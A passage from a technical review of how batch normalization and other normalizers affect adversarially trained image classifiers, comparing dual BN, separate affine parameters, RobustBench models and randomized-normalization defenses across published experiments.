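With this γ′, σ_mix cancels and leaves γ(x − μ_mix)/σ_adv. The second term of β′ then replaces μ_mix with μ_adv. For the invented channel in the earlier illustration of shared statistics, these formulas give the adversarial scale of 0.83 and offset of −0.25.

Separate statistics can't fully replace separate affine parameters. Separate affine parameters let a network choose each channel's gain, γ/σ, and its offset freely for each kind of image. If only the statistics are separate, the adversarial gain must equal the clean gain times σ_clean/σ_adv, and training can change that ratio only by changing the activations.

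If separate affine parameters work as well as dual BN, that result fits both the two-domain and the two-task hypotheses. A better test is to share γ and β but keep the statistics from mixing, either by separating them or by using batch-free normalization. If mixed statistics are the whole problem, this should restore robustness.

The equivalence is exact only when the statistics are fixed. In training mode they change with every batch, so γ′ and β′ would have to change with them. Gradient descent may also fail to find an equivalent solution even when one exists.

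### Separate parameters on ImageNet

Rebuffi and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on clean and adversarial ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to ε = 4/255. When both kinds of image went through the same normalization layers, robust accuracy ended near zero, whether the network used batch, layer or group normalization. Sharing BN statistics but using separate γ and β for each kind raised robust accuracy to more than 34%, matching dual BN. Separate γ and β also brought layer and group normalization to about the same level.

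The failures of layer and group normalization are the more telling result, because neither method mixes the statistics of clean and adversarial pictures.

The BN comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing parameters, because it also changed how the adversarial branch trained. In the network with separate affine parameters, that branch always used the stored running statistics, even during training. When the statistics are fixed in this way, separate affine parameters can exactly replace separate statistics.

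Like NoFrost, the networks with group normalization had standardized weights, but these didn't prevent the collapse. That makes standardized weights a less likely explanation for NoFrost's robustness.

### The dispute over group normalization

Xie and Yuille had reported the opposite result for group normalization. Their network, which shared all its parameters, had 67.5% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy under attack fell by only half a percentage point, to 39.0%, when the number of attack steps rose from 500 to 2,000. The network slightly outperformed the adversarial branch of dual BN on both clean and adversarial images.

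Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own untargeted attack, which can reveal failures that Xie and Yuille's weaker, random-target attack misses.

The number of steps in the training attacks may matter as much. One study used 30 and the other used two, and Xie and Yuille's own shared-BN networks had collapsed when trained with short attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that one-step training attacks left a transformer with no robustness, even when it had separate parameters for adversarial pictures. They suspected *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network learns to defeat a weak training attack without becoming robust. The transformer's first layer developed degenerate filters, as did the first layer of a fully shared transformer trained with two-step attacks. The shared group-normalization network may have failed for the same reason.

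In a later comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks at ε = 16/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD-10 and accuracy under AutoAttack, in that order. The right-hand column is for the adversarial branch.

| Network | Shared γ and β | Separate γ and β |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, batch normalization | 93.7%, 29.9%, 0.5% | 61.8%, 31.7%, 22.5% (statistics also separate) |
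| ResNet, group normalization | 81.9%, 21.9%, 14.5% | 70.3%, 29.4%, 18.3% |
| ResNet, layer normalization | 75.1%, 18.8%, 11.8% | 62.6%, 27.0%, 16.9% |
| ResNet, instance normalization | 92.6%, 23.1%, 1.2% | 52.3%, 25.3%, 16.1% |
| Transformer, layer normalization | 92.2%, 33.6%, 1.8% | 58.0%, 30.1%, 12.4% |

Xie and Yuille were partly right to blame mixed batch statistics for BN's low robustness. Group normalization with shared parameters keeps 14.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, far more than BN's 0.5%, although separate parameters add 3.8 points. But instance normalization and the transformer do almost as badly as BN, even though neither has batch statistics to mix.

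The three networks that collapsed all had clean accuracy above 92%, close to the 94.0% of an ordinarily trained ResNet. The two that kept some robustness had 75% and 82%. The collapsed networks seem to have stayed close to ordinary classifiers while learning to defeat the ten-step attack used in training. Doing so lowers both losses without giving real robustness. Mixed statistics may make that outcome more likely, but it can happen without them.

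### A transformer with two class tokens

Rebuffi and colleagues also showed that the separate parameters need not be in the normalization layers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a classification token, which starts with the same learned values for every picture, and the tokens then exchange information from layer to layer. In this version, the final classifier averages the patch tokens and ignores the classification token, which can affect the answer only by influencing the patch tokens.

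The team gave the network two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for adversarial ones, and shared all other parameters. The choice of token puts the network in clean or robust mode. The team trained with two-step attacks and tested with 40-step attacks, both at ε = 4/255. The table compares the tokens with other choices of which parameters to separate in a network with 86 million parameters.

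| Separate part | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy, clean mode | Clean accuracy, robust mode | Robust accuracy, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56% | 77.69% | 49.87% |
| Layer normalization's γ and β | 38,000 | 83.63% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Position embedding | 151,000 | 83.65% | 77.75% | 49.99% |
| Patch embedding | 591,000 | 83.51% | 77.68% | 50.69% |

With everything shared, mixed training gave 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness. The shared network probably lacked a signal for which task to perform, rather than the capacity for both, since a second token of 768 numbers adds almost no capacity.

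The robust mode was still 6.3 points behind pure adversarial training, which reached 56.19% robust accuracy. Increasing the adversarial loss's share of the total loss from 0.5 to 0.6 narrowed that gap, raising robust accuracy to 52.19% and clean accuracy in clean mode to 83.76%. Gradient masking doesn't explain these results, because the robust mode still had 49.55% accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack, compared with 54.15% for pure adversarial training.

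The two modes are different classifiers, as they are in dual BN, so nobody gets 83.76% and 52.19% at once. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore tried blending the tokens:

token = w · clean token + (1 − w) · adversarial token

As w rises from 0 to 1, the network loses robustness smoothly and gains clean accuracy, which is 78.25% at w = 0, 81.49% at w = 0.5 and 83.69% at w = 0.9. Each blend is a single classifier that runs once per picture. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gave a slightly better trade-off but took twice the computation.

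Blending works because the two modes share nearly all their weights. When the team instead averaged all the weights of an ordinarily trained transformer and an adversarially trained one, the resulting model classified 0.14% of clean images correctly. As with λ in once-for-all training, the operator has to choose w in advance.

### Separating one thing at a time

Zhang and colleagues separated the statistics while keeping γ and β shared, the test that Rebuffi and colleagues had left out. They again used 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD-10 and accuracy under AutoAttack, in that order.

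| What is separate | Branch used | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | single | 88.1%, 49.8%, 7.0% | 93.7%, 29.9%, 0.5% |
| Statistics, γ and β (dual BN) | adversarial | 82.8%, 51.3%, 46.2% | 61.8%, 31.7%, 23.1% |
| γ and β only | adversarial | 81.9%, 51.0%, 44.6% | 60.0%, 30.9%, 23.4% |
| Statistics only | adversarial | 85.5%, 49.4%, 43.0% | 55.9%, 21.9%, 10.6% |
| Statistics only | clean | 89.2%, 49.5%, 43.0% | 86.4%, 1.1%, 0.0% |

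The paper gives dual BN's AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 as 23.1% in some tables and 22.5% in others, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

Separate affine parameters match dual BN at 16/255 and come within 1.6 points of it at 8/255, as expected from the algebra. Separate statistics recover 36 of the 39 points that dual BN adds at 8/255, but only 10 of 23 at 16/255. PGD-10 would not have revealed the result at 8/255, because all the networks score between 49% and 52% under that attack.

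Zhang and colleagues conclude that the affine parameters matter more. That is true at the larger limit, but at the smaller one, which is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, separate statistics accounted for nearly all of the effect without separate trainable parameters. Both branches were also about equally robust. The clean branch alone had 89.2% clean accuracy and 43.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which arguably makes it the most useful single classifier in the table. It beats shared BN on both measures. Compared with dual BN, its robust accuracy is 3.2 points lower and its clean accuracy is 6.4 points higher.

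The effect of perturbation size is evidence against the two-domain hypothesis. Larger perturbations should push clean and adversarial activations further apart, so separate statistics should help more at 16/255, but they helped less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because training at 16/255 is much harder.

At 16/255, the two branches of the network with separate statistics have the same weights, γ, and β, yet one has 10.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other has 0.0%. Their clean accuracies differ by 30 points. Evidently, swapping the statistics alone can make a network robust or fragile if training has made the two sets different enough.

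### Training with the wrong statistics

Zhang and colleagues also tried normalizing adversarial images with statistics from clean ones during training. In pure adversarial training, they used the clean images only to compute the statistics, not directly in the loss. Accuracy under PGD-10 was about the same as with the usual method.

They then swapped the statistics in mixed training at 16/255, so that clean images used the adversarial statistics and adversarial images used the clean ones. The adversarial branch reached 59.6% clean accuracy and 22.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.8% and 22.5% for ordinary dual BN.

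They found this puzzling because statistics from clean images and from adversarial images each work on their own, so a mixture of the two shouldn't reduce AutoAttack accuracy to 0.5%. In both successful experiments, the adversarial images had their own γ and β, so training could probably compensate for whichever statistics the layer used. With a single BN, the same γ and β also had to work for clean images. Swapped training shows that adversarial images don't need their own statistics, but not that the two sets of statistics are similar.

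### How far apart the statistics are

Xie and Yuille's plot of running statistics did not separate the effect of the images from that of each branch's own γ and β. Zhang and colleagues therefore passed both clean and adversarial images through each branch of a dual BN network and collected the statistics. In 20 randomly chosen channels of an early layer, the statistics differed little between clean and adversarial images in the same branch, but a great deal between branches, even for the same images. In the adversarial branch, the gap between clean and adversarial statistics was close to zero in every layer.

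That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Adversarial training teaches this branch to respond to a perturbed image much as it does to the original, so a small gap there is a sign that training worked. The networks that matter most for the two-domain hypothesis are those that fail with a single BN, and measuring a dual BN network can't show how far apart the statistics were in those networks.

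In another test, random noise of up to 16/255 reduced an ordinarily trained ResNet's accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack of the same size reduced it to zero. Yet the noise and the attack shifted the BN statistics by similar amounts. The harmful part of an attack may not show up in a channel's mean and variance. For example, if an attack makes the network classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats, a channel that responds to dogs may keep the same mean and variance over the whole batch.

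### Changing the statistics after training

Zhang and colleagues next took trained dual BN networks and changed only the statistics. They either copied the statistics from the other branch or recalibrated them by passing the other kind of image through the same branch and recording new averages. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| γ and β | Statistics | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
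| Adversarial | original | 46.2% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial | copied from the clean branch | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial | recalibrated on clean images | 46.6% | 24.4% |
| Clean | original, copied or recalibrated | 0.1% or less | 0.0% |

Both the copied and the recalibrated statistics came from clean images, but only the copied ones reduced robustness. They describe activations in a branch with different affine parameters, so they don't fit the branch that receives them, while the recalibrated ones do. In these networks, γ and β determine whether a branch is robust, provided that its statistics were collected with the same γ and β in place.

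### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the two-task hypothesis, is that clean accuracy and robustness are different tasks that need some trainable parameters of their own. Networks that learn several tasks commonly share their early layers and separate their last ones, so the team tested the hypothesis by giving a ResNet two output layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Both kinds of image shared all the earlier layers, including the BN layers, whose statistics were computed from a mix of the two.

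At 16/255, the adversarial output layer had 60.7% clean accuracy and 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the clean output layer had 91.4% clean accuracy and 1.3% under AutoAttack. The adversarial layer's robust accuracy is six points below dual BN's, but far above the 0.5% of a fully shared network. Mixed statistics therefore don't prevent a network from becoming robust.

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues added no parameters. They kept a single BN and added a consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the network's predictions for a clean image and its adversarial version. TRADES uses a similar penalty.

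| Network at ε = 16/255 | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single BN | 93.7% | 29.9% | 0.5% |
| Single BN with consistency loss | 68.9% | 33.6% | 23.6% |
| Dual BN, adversarial branch | 61.8% | 31.7% | 22.5% |

Adding the penalty to single BN lowers clean accuracy by 25 points. But the resulting model outperforms the adversarial branch of dual BN on all three measures, and it is a single classifier with shared statistics and parameters.

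This success counts against the two-domain hypothesis, but it also poses a problem for the strict two-task hypothesis, because the network had no separate parameters. Zhang and colleagues take a broader view, in which a method can either give the tasks separate parameters or bring them closer together. Almost any improvement to mixed training would fit that description, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The remedy is also unreliable, since logit pairing, a similar penalty, had added only 2.1 points to Xie and Yuille's shared-BN network on ImageNet.

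The hypothesis explains why separate affine parameters matter more at larger perturbation limits. As ε grows, the robust task moves further from the clean one, and the advantage of dual BN over separate statistics alone rises from 3.2 points at 8/255 to 12.5 at 16/255. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why single BN collapses at 8/255. With separate statistics, a network with one shared set of trainable parameters reached 43.0% robust accuracy at that limit, so a conflict between tasks can't be the main reason that the network with shared statistics kept only 7.0%.

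Training on adversarial images can also improve accuracy on clean ones, so the two tasks don't simply compete. In Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer, it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points over ordinary training, and giving the adversarial images more weight improved both its clean and robust modes.

### Training only the BN layers

Experiments that freeze the rest of the network show how much robustness comes from training γ and β alone. The table gives fuller results from Walter and colleagues, who adversarially trained only parts of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 1,000 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. They started from an ordinarily trained network in all but the last two rows.

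| What adversarial training changed | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Statistics | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| γ and β | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Statistics, γ and β | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Statistics, γ, β, first convolution and output layer | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| BN layers only, with random filters | 56.7% | 2.0% |
| Whole network, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |

The second row directly tests the idea that ordinary networks fail because they normalize adversarial images with statistics from clean ones. Replacing those statistics with ones from adversarial images left the network as fragile as before.

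The row for γ and β alone is more surprising. With the statistics frozen, γ and β can still give every channel any multiplier and offset, so this network could in principle have computed the same function as the one in the next row. Yet it was 47 points less accurate on clean images and 15 points less robust. Gradient descent may have failed to find the better solution. Alternatively, the layers may have used batch statistics during training but outdated stored averages at test time, which would produce the kind of mismatch that Zhang and colleagues created by copying statistics between branches. Walter and colleagues don't say which statistics the layers used during this training.

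Walter and colleagues' view is that the retrained BN layers work by switching off channels that attacks could exploit. The row with random filters supports this, because it suggests that the layers need useful features to select from. Full adversarial training was still 12 points more robust, so it must also produce filters that ordinary training doesn't.

Zeise and Vlaar take up the same question in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper. They use adversarial training or pre-training for only part of the network and vary how they optimize the BN layers. These layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters, according to Vlaar's post about the project. The abstract and the post describe a large effect but give no robust accuracies to compare with those of Walter and colleagues.

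### What remains of the two-domain hypothesis

The two-domain hypothesis is not a valid general explanation for the failure of mixed training. Networks with shared statistics became robust when they had separate affine parameters, two output layers or a consistency loss. Networks without batch statistics, including transformers, collapsed when all their parameters were shared.

Mixing clean and adversarial statistics still seems to harm some networks with BN. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, keeping the statistics apart restored most of the lost robustness at 8/255, and group and layer normalization avoided the worst of the collapse at 16/255. It isn't clear why mixing does harm, since the clean and adversarial statistics differed so little in the dual BN networks. Recording both sets of statistics while a single-BN network trains, until its accuracy under AutoAttack collapses, would show whether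 they move apart before the collapse.

The idea of separate domains works better for images that actually come from different sources. Tareen and Yuan report that a network with one set of BN layers has poor accuracy when it learns handwritten digits, clothing and color photographs together. They also cite Adaptive Batch Normalization, an earlier method that adapts a trained network to a new kind of image by changing only its BN statistics. Changing only the statistics did not help Walter and colleagues' ordinary network under attack.

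*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* still uses the two-domain explanation for adversarial images to justify AR-AT's separate BN layers. Those layers also separate the affine parameters, γ and β, so AR-AT's gains fit either hypothesis. Training AR-AT with separate statistics but shared affine parameters would show how much the statistics contribute.

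## Layer and group normalization in adversarially trained networks

Benz and colleagues found that layer and group normalization make ordinarily trained networks easier to attack, as batch normalization does. Rebuffi and colleagues found that both alternatives fail in mixed training when clean and adversarial images share every parameter. Neither result shows which normalizer works best when every training image is adversarial.

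A fair test would train the same network with each normalizer and attack each version with AutoAttack. The training recipe should stay the same except for the learning rate, which needs separate tuning because a rate chosen for BN may work badly with another normalizer. Minor training details can matter as much as the normalizer. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can vary by about five points between two common recipes that differ only in weight decay, the attack's random starting point and the BN mode used during the attack.

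Few published experiments come close to this standard. Both experiments described here used small images and ResNet-family networks, with no mention of retuning the learning rate for each normalizer. No such comparison seems to exist for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows layer normalization and other features from transformers.

### Changing only the normalizer

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran the better of the two experiments in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet and a 32-layer WideResNet against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, running every version for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Besides the usual four normalizers, they tested batch group normalization, which computes its statistics over the whole batch, like BN, but pools several channels together. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy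 under AutoAttack.

| Data and network | Batch | Batch group | Group | Layer | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 81.8%, 47.7% | 77.3%, 46.1% | 76.7%, 41.8% | 79.8%, 41.5% | 77.1%, 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 85.3%, 52.2% | 83.7%, 51.4% | 83.5%, 48.0% | 83.2%, 46.4% | 84.1%, 46.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 55.8%, 24.5% | 53.2%, 23.3% | 51.0%, 21.0% | 48.8%, 20.0% | 52.9%, 19.3% |
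| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 60.1%, 28.4% | 58.5%, 26.9% | 59.1%, 25.8% | 57.1%, 25.7% | 56.7%, 24.3% |

BN had the highest clean and robust accuracy in all four rows. Under AutoAttack, it led group and layer normalization by 2.6 to 6.2 points. Gradient masking doesn't explain the ranking, because accuracy dropped by a similar amount from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack for each of the four usual normalizers, between 3.8 and 4.5 points for the ResNet on CIFAR-10.

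BN's lead is only partly due to its higher clean accuracy. Of the CIFAR-10 images that each ResNet classified correctly, the share still classified correctly under AutoAttack was 58% with BN, 55% with group normalization, 52% with layer normalization and 50% with instance normalization. When Sridhar and colleagues compared BN with no normalization, this share hardly changed.

The columns for batch group and group normalization are the most informative to compare, because both methods used the same setting for grouping channels. The main difference is whether the statistics come from the batch or from a single image. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other, but batch statistics gave 4.3 points more robust accuracy in the ResNet and 3.4 more in the WideResNet. Dependence on the batch therefore seems to be an advantage in pure adversarial training, possibly because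 the noise in batch statistics limits overfitting, as Ioffe and Szegedy argued for ordinary training.

The other experiment, in *Batch Group Normalization* (2020), trained and tested a ten-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 using a four-step attack with a perturbation limit of about 4/255. Accuracy under this attack was 48.8% with BN, 48.5% with instance normalization, 44.4% with group normalization and 44.2% with layer normalization. Group and layer normalization trailed BN by about as much as Dong and colleagues found, but instance normalization, which came last in their comparison, nearly matched BN here. Batch group normalization beat BN by 0.9 points in this experiment but lost to it in all four of the later comparisons. Differences of about a point between normalizers therefore don't hold from one setup to another.

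The shared learning rate is the main weakness of both experiments. BN's lead is about as large as the differences that details of the training recipe can produce, so retuning could shrink or remove it.

### A theory that predicts the opposite

Dong and colleagues also calculated how much of an attack's gradient passes back through each layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, ŷ the normalized activations, and G the number of activations that share a mean and standard deviation. For group normalization, the squared size of the gradient at the layer's input is

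(γ/σ)² · ( ‖g‖² − (Σg)²/G − (g · ŷ)²/G )

For BN in inference mode, only the first term in the brackets remains. The two subtracted terms correspond to shifting all the activations in a group equally and scaling them all by the same factor. Group normalization cancels both changes, whereas BN's fixed map passes them on. With equal γ and σ, group normalization should therefore be less sensitive to attack than BN, and instance normalization, which has the smallest groups, should be the least sensitive of the three.

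In the experiments, instance normalization was the least robust in three of the four rows, probably because the assumption of equal σ is wrong. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 1 across the training set but only 0.2 within one image. With γ = 1, BN multiplies a change to that image by 1, while instance normalization multiplies it by 5, apart from the shifts and stretches it cancels. Images with little variation in some channels could therefore be easy to attack. Comparing γ/σ for images that are still classified correctly after an attack and those that aren't would test this explanation.

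### The strongest models on RobustBench

The most robust published models use different normalizers, so copying them doesn't settle which one to choose. The table shows selected models from the ImageNet list in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, and from the CIFAR-10 list on the RobustBench website. The perturbation limits are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The lists don't record normalizers, so the table gives the one each architecture normally uses.

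| Data and rank | Network | Normalizer | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1st | Swin-L, a transformer | layer | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, 5th | ConvNeXt-L | layer | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ImageNet, 7th | ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | layer | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet, 17th | RaWideResNet-101-2 | batch | 73.4% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 1st | WideResNet-94-16 | batch | 93.7% | 73.7% |
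| CIFAR-10, 44th | XCiT-L12, a transformer | mainly layer | 91.7% | 57.6% |

The top 16 models on RobustBench's ImageNet list are transformers, ConvNeXts or combinations of the two, and so use layer normalization. The top 43 on its CIFAR-10 list are convolutional networks, mostly WideResNets with batch normalization. The top two on its CIFAR-100 list are also WideResNets. The newest entries in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 lists date from 2024.

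The seventh ImageNet model comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which compared ConvNeXts with vision transformers and found that small changes to the design and the training scheme greatly affected robustness. The most important change was to the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. A stem made of convolutions replaced one that cuts the image into separate patches. The models that have since overtaken this one are Swin transformers, other large ConvNeXts and a combination of the two, so the leading models still use layer normalization.

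Training and model size affect these rankings too much for any effect of the normalizer to be visible. Swin-B appears four times in the ImageNet list with the same normalizer, yet its robust accuracy ranges from 38.3% to 56.2%. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts range from 49.5% for the smallest to 57.7% for the largest. Pre-training also differs, and the leading Swin-L used masked image modeling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

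Models trained with the same software toolkit can still differ in training recipe. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained many ImageNet models and reported accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.4% for Swin-B, 41.0% for a 101-layer ResNet with BN and 39.2% for a small vision transformer. Its basic recipe for convolutional networks was 90 epochs with simple cropping and flipping, while transformers got 300 epochs, a different optimizer and much heavier image augmentation.

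On CIFAR-10, extra data explains much of the transformers' low ranking. The leading WideResNet was trained with 300 million synthetic images, while the entry for the highest-ranked transformer lists none. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on 50 million synthetic images. Their largest model reached 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.7% for the leading WideResNet. In a shorter experiment with a smaller transformer, increasing the synthetic share of the training data from zero to 90% raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%.

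The best result also took 10,000 epochs. After 2,000 epochs, the smaller transformer had 71.3% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for a WideResNet with about three times as many parameters. The transformer's clean accuracy was 94.4% with the Lion optimizer but 75.1% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, while a WideResNet did about equally well with either. A training recipe developed for networks with BN can therefore make another kind of network look much worse than it is, although transformers differ from WideResNets in much more than their normalizer.

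### Choosing the normalizer at random

Dong and colleagues compared normalizers to build a defense, *random normalization aggregation*. In the CIFAR-10 version, every normalization layer contains both BN and instance normalization and picks one at random each time an image passes through. Twenty such layers give about a million (2²⁰) possible paths, all sharing the same filters. An attacker who knows every weight still doesn't know which path will classify the image. During training, PGD is used to create an adversarial image against one random path, and the network learns to classify that image along another.

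With this defense, the ResNet had 84.3% clean accuracy and 65.6% under AutoAttack, 18 points more robust accuracy than with BN alone. But other figures in the same table suggest that the attacks were failing for the wrong reason:

- Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 60.7%, lower than under AutoAttack, which should have been the harder test.
- Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 84.45%, slightly higher than the 84.29% on unmodified images. This attack was weak to begin with, since the network with BN kept 78.5%.
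- Under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, the random network kept 76.7%, while none of the ResNets with a single normalizer kept more than 2.3%.

DeepFool moves an image just across the decision boundary. If the next pass uses a different path, the boundary shifts slightly and the image can end up back on the correct side. An attacker could avoid this by pushing the image a little further.

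A proper attack looks for one perturbation δ that works on most paths, by solving

maximize over δ: the average over paths p of L(f(x + δ; p), y)

In *expectation over transformation*, the attacker samples several paths at each step, computes the gradient on each and moves the image along their average. Dong and colleagues mention this method in their review of earlier work but don't include it in their main experiments. There, they attack one random path and then test the image on another.

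To estimate how much averaging can help, suppose the gradient on each path is the sum of a part common to all paths and an independent random part of the same size. The gradient from one path then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the common part. Averaging over 20 paths shrinks the random part by a factor of √20 and raises the similarity to 0.98. In this model, the attacker can therefore average over a small sample of paths instead of trying a million.

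The paths seem to have much in common. PGD images made on one path reduced accuracy to about 61% on paths that differed in ten of the 20 layers. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks with different normalizers were weaker, mostly leaving accuracy around 70%. Randomness also gives an attacker repeated chances. If an image fools the network on 35% of passes, and each pass draws a new path, submitting it three times gives a 73% chance of at least one success.

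RobustBench excludes networks with random components for this reason. Croce and colleagues explain that such defenses often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. One such defense, BaRT, which applied image transformations chosen at random from a set of 25, lasted three years before Sitawarin and colleagues broke it with an attack designed for it. Until someone attacks random normalization aggregation by averaging over its paths, its 65.6% isn't comparable with the 47.7% for BN. The same caution applies to *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (Dong and Xu, 2023), a later defense by two members of the team that randomizes filters instead of normalizers.

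### Transformers with no normalization statistics

Dynamic tanh, the S-shaped replacement for layer normalization in transformers, would allow a much cleaner comparison than the leaderboards do. In *Transformers without Normalization*, each normalization layer becomes

γ · tanh(αx) + β

The replacement removes the mean and variance and adds one learned number, α, which usually starts at 0.5. It keeps the affine parameters and the rest of the network, including the ordinary activation functions. If an adversarially trained transformer became more robust after this change, then computing statistics from each image had plausibly been making it less robust.

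Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with dynamic tanh or with the error function that replaces it in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*. To keep the training of large language models stable, *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proposes a version of dynamic tanh that limits how fast the variance of the activations can grow. It also notes that the original dynamic tanh can saturate, or flatten out, on large inputs.

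Saturation would be a particular problem in adversarial training. With α = 0.5, the slope of tanh(αx) is 0.5 at x = 0 but about 0.005 at x = 6, so a unit with large activations passes back almost no gradient. PGD uses that gradient both to create the training images and to test the finished network. A saturated transformer could therefore train on weak attacks and then appear robust to similar ones, as Xie and Yuille's networks did after training on short attacks.

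## Which statistics to use when attacking and testing

A network with BN computes one function in training mode and another in inference mode, so an attacker has to choose which one to attack. The same choice arises when PGD generates the images for adversarial training, and again in the last epochs, when the network is being prepared to run on stored statistics. It also arises at test time, where some researchers have proposed replacing the stored statistics with those of the test batch.

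### Making the training images

In early work on adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the network in training mode, while the code for TRADES used inference mode. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the two in pure adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The weight update uses batch statistics in both cases, so only the mode during the attack differs. Each cell gives accuracy with attacks in training mode, then in inference mode.

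| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% → 83.48% | 48.51% → 48.75% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% → 84.11% | 48.72% → 48.95% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% → 86.33% | 51.58% → 51.24% |
| GoogleNet | 83.97% → 85.26% | 48.73% → 48.83% |
| DPN-26 | 83.67% → 84.56% | 48.50% → 48.30% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% → 87.38% | 52.19% → 51.93% |

Attacking in inference mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points in all six networks. Robust accuracy changed by at most 0.34 points, rising in three networks and falling in three. With TRADES, the same change raised the WideResNet's clean accuracy from 84.0% to 85.5% and left its accuracy under AutoAttack at 53.8%.

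The BN mode therefore explains almost none of the five-point gap in robustness between two common recipes, while weight decay explains most of it. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 52.2%. The code page for *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* rates weight decay "critical" and BN mode "useful", and its recommended recipe runs the attack with BN in inference mode.

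The team argues for inference mode because every forward pass in training mode updates BN's running statistics, even though PGD doesn't change the network's weights. With ten attack steps, training updates the statistics eleven times for each weight update, and ten of those times it uses images that PGD hasn't finished. If each update gives the new batch a weight of 0.1, a common default, the finished adversarial images supply only about 15% of the running statistics. The team says this blurs the distribution that BN uses at test time.

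Blurring doesn't explain the gain in clean accuracy very well. Half-finished adversarial images are closer to clean images than finished ones are, so including them should, if anything, make the stored statistics suit clean images better.

A slightly weaker training attack may be a better explanation. In training mode, PGD attacks the same function that the weight update will use, including each image's effect on the batch mean and variance. In inference mode it attacks a slightly different function, so the images may raise the loss slightly less during the update. Weaker training attacks tend to raise clean accuracy. When Xie and Yuille cut the training attack from 30 steps to five in pure adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 67.0%. Attacking in training mode but updating the running statistics only on the finished adversarial images could separate the two explanations.

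### The last ten epochs

Even if the attack doesn't change the running statistics, the network trains with batch statistics and is tested with running ones. In ordinary training the two usually agree by the end, so the switch does little harm. Xie and Yuille checked whether this also holds for their 152-layer ResNet trained only on adversarial ImageNet images. They compared the running statistics of 20 randomly chosen channels with the statistics of two random batches. The means were almost the same, but the variances differed in some channels. For example, if a channel's standard deviation is 1.2 in the batches but its running value is 1, the channel's gain is 20% higher at test time than in training.

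Their remedy was to train normally for 100 epochs and then use the running statistics for the last ten. BN is then the same fixed map in training as at test time, and the weights can adjust to it. This requires no extra computation. The learning rate has already dropped for the last time, at epoch 95, so the weights are changing slowly enough for the stored averages to stay roughly accurate.

| Statistics in the last ten epochs | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
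|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 62.3% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| Running | 62.1% | 52.4% | 50.3% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 42.2% |

The 3.0-point gain shows up only under long attacks, and a ten-step test would have missed it. The switch helped by 1.3 to 3.3 points in all 12 combinations of training method and training attack that were tested, so the gain wasn't a fluke of one network.

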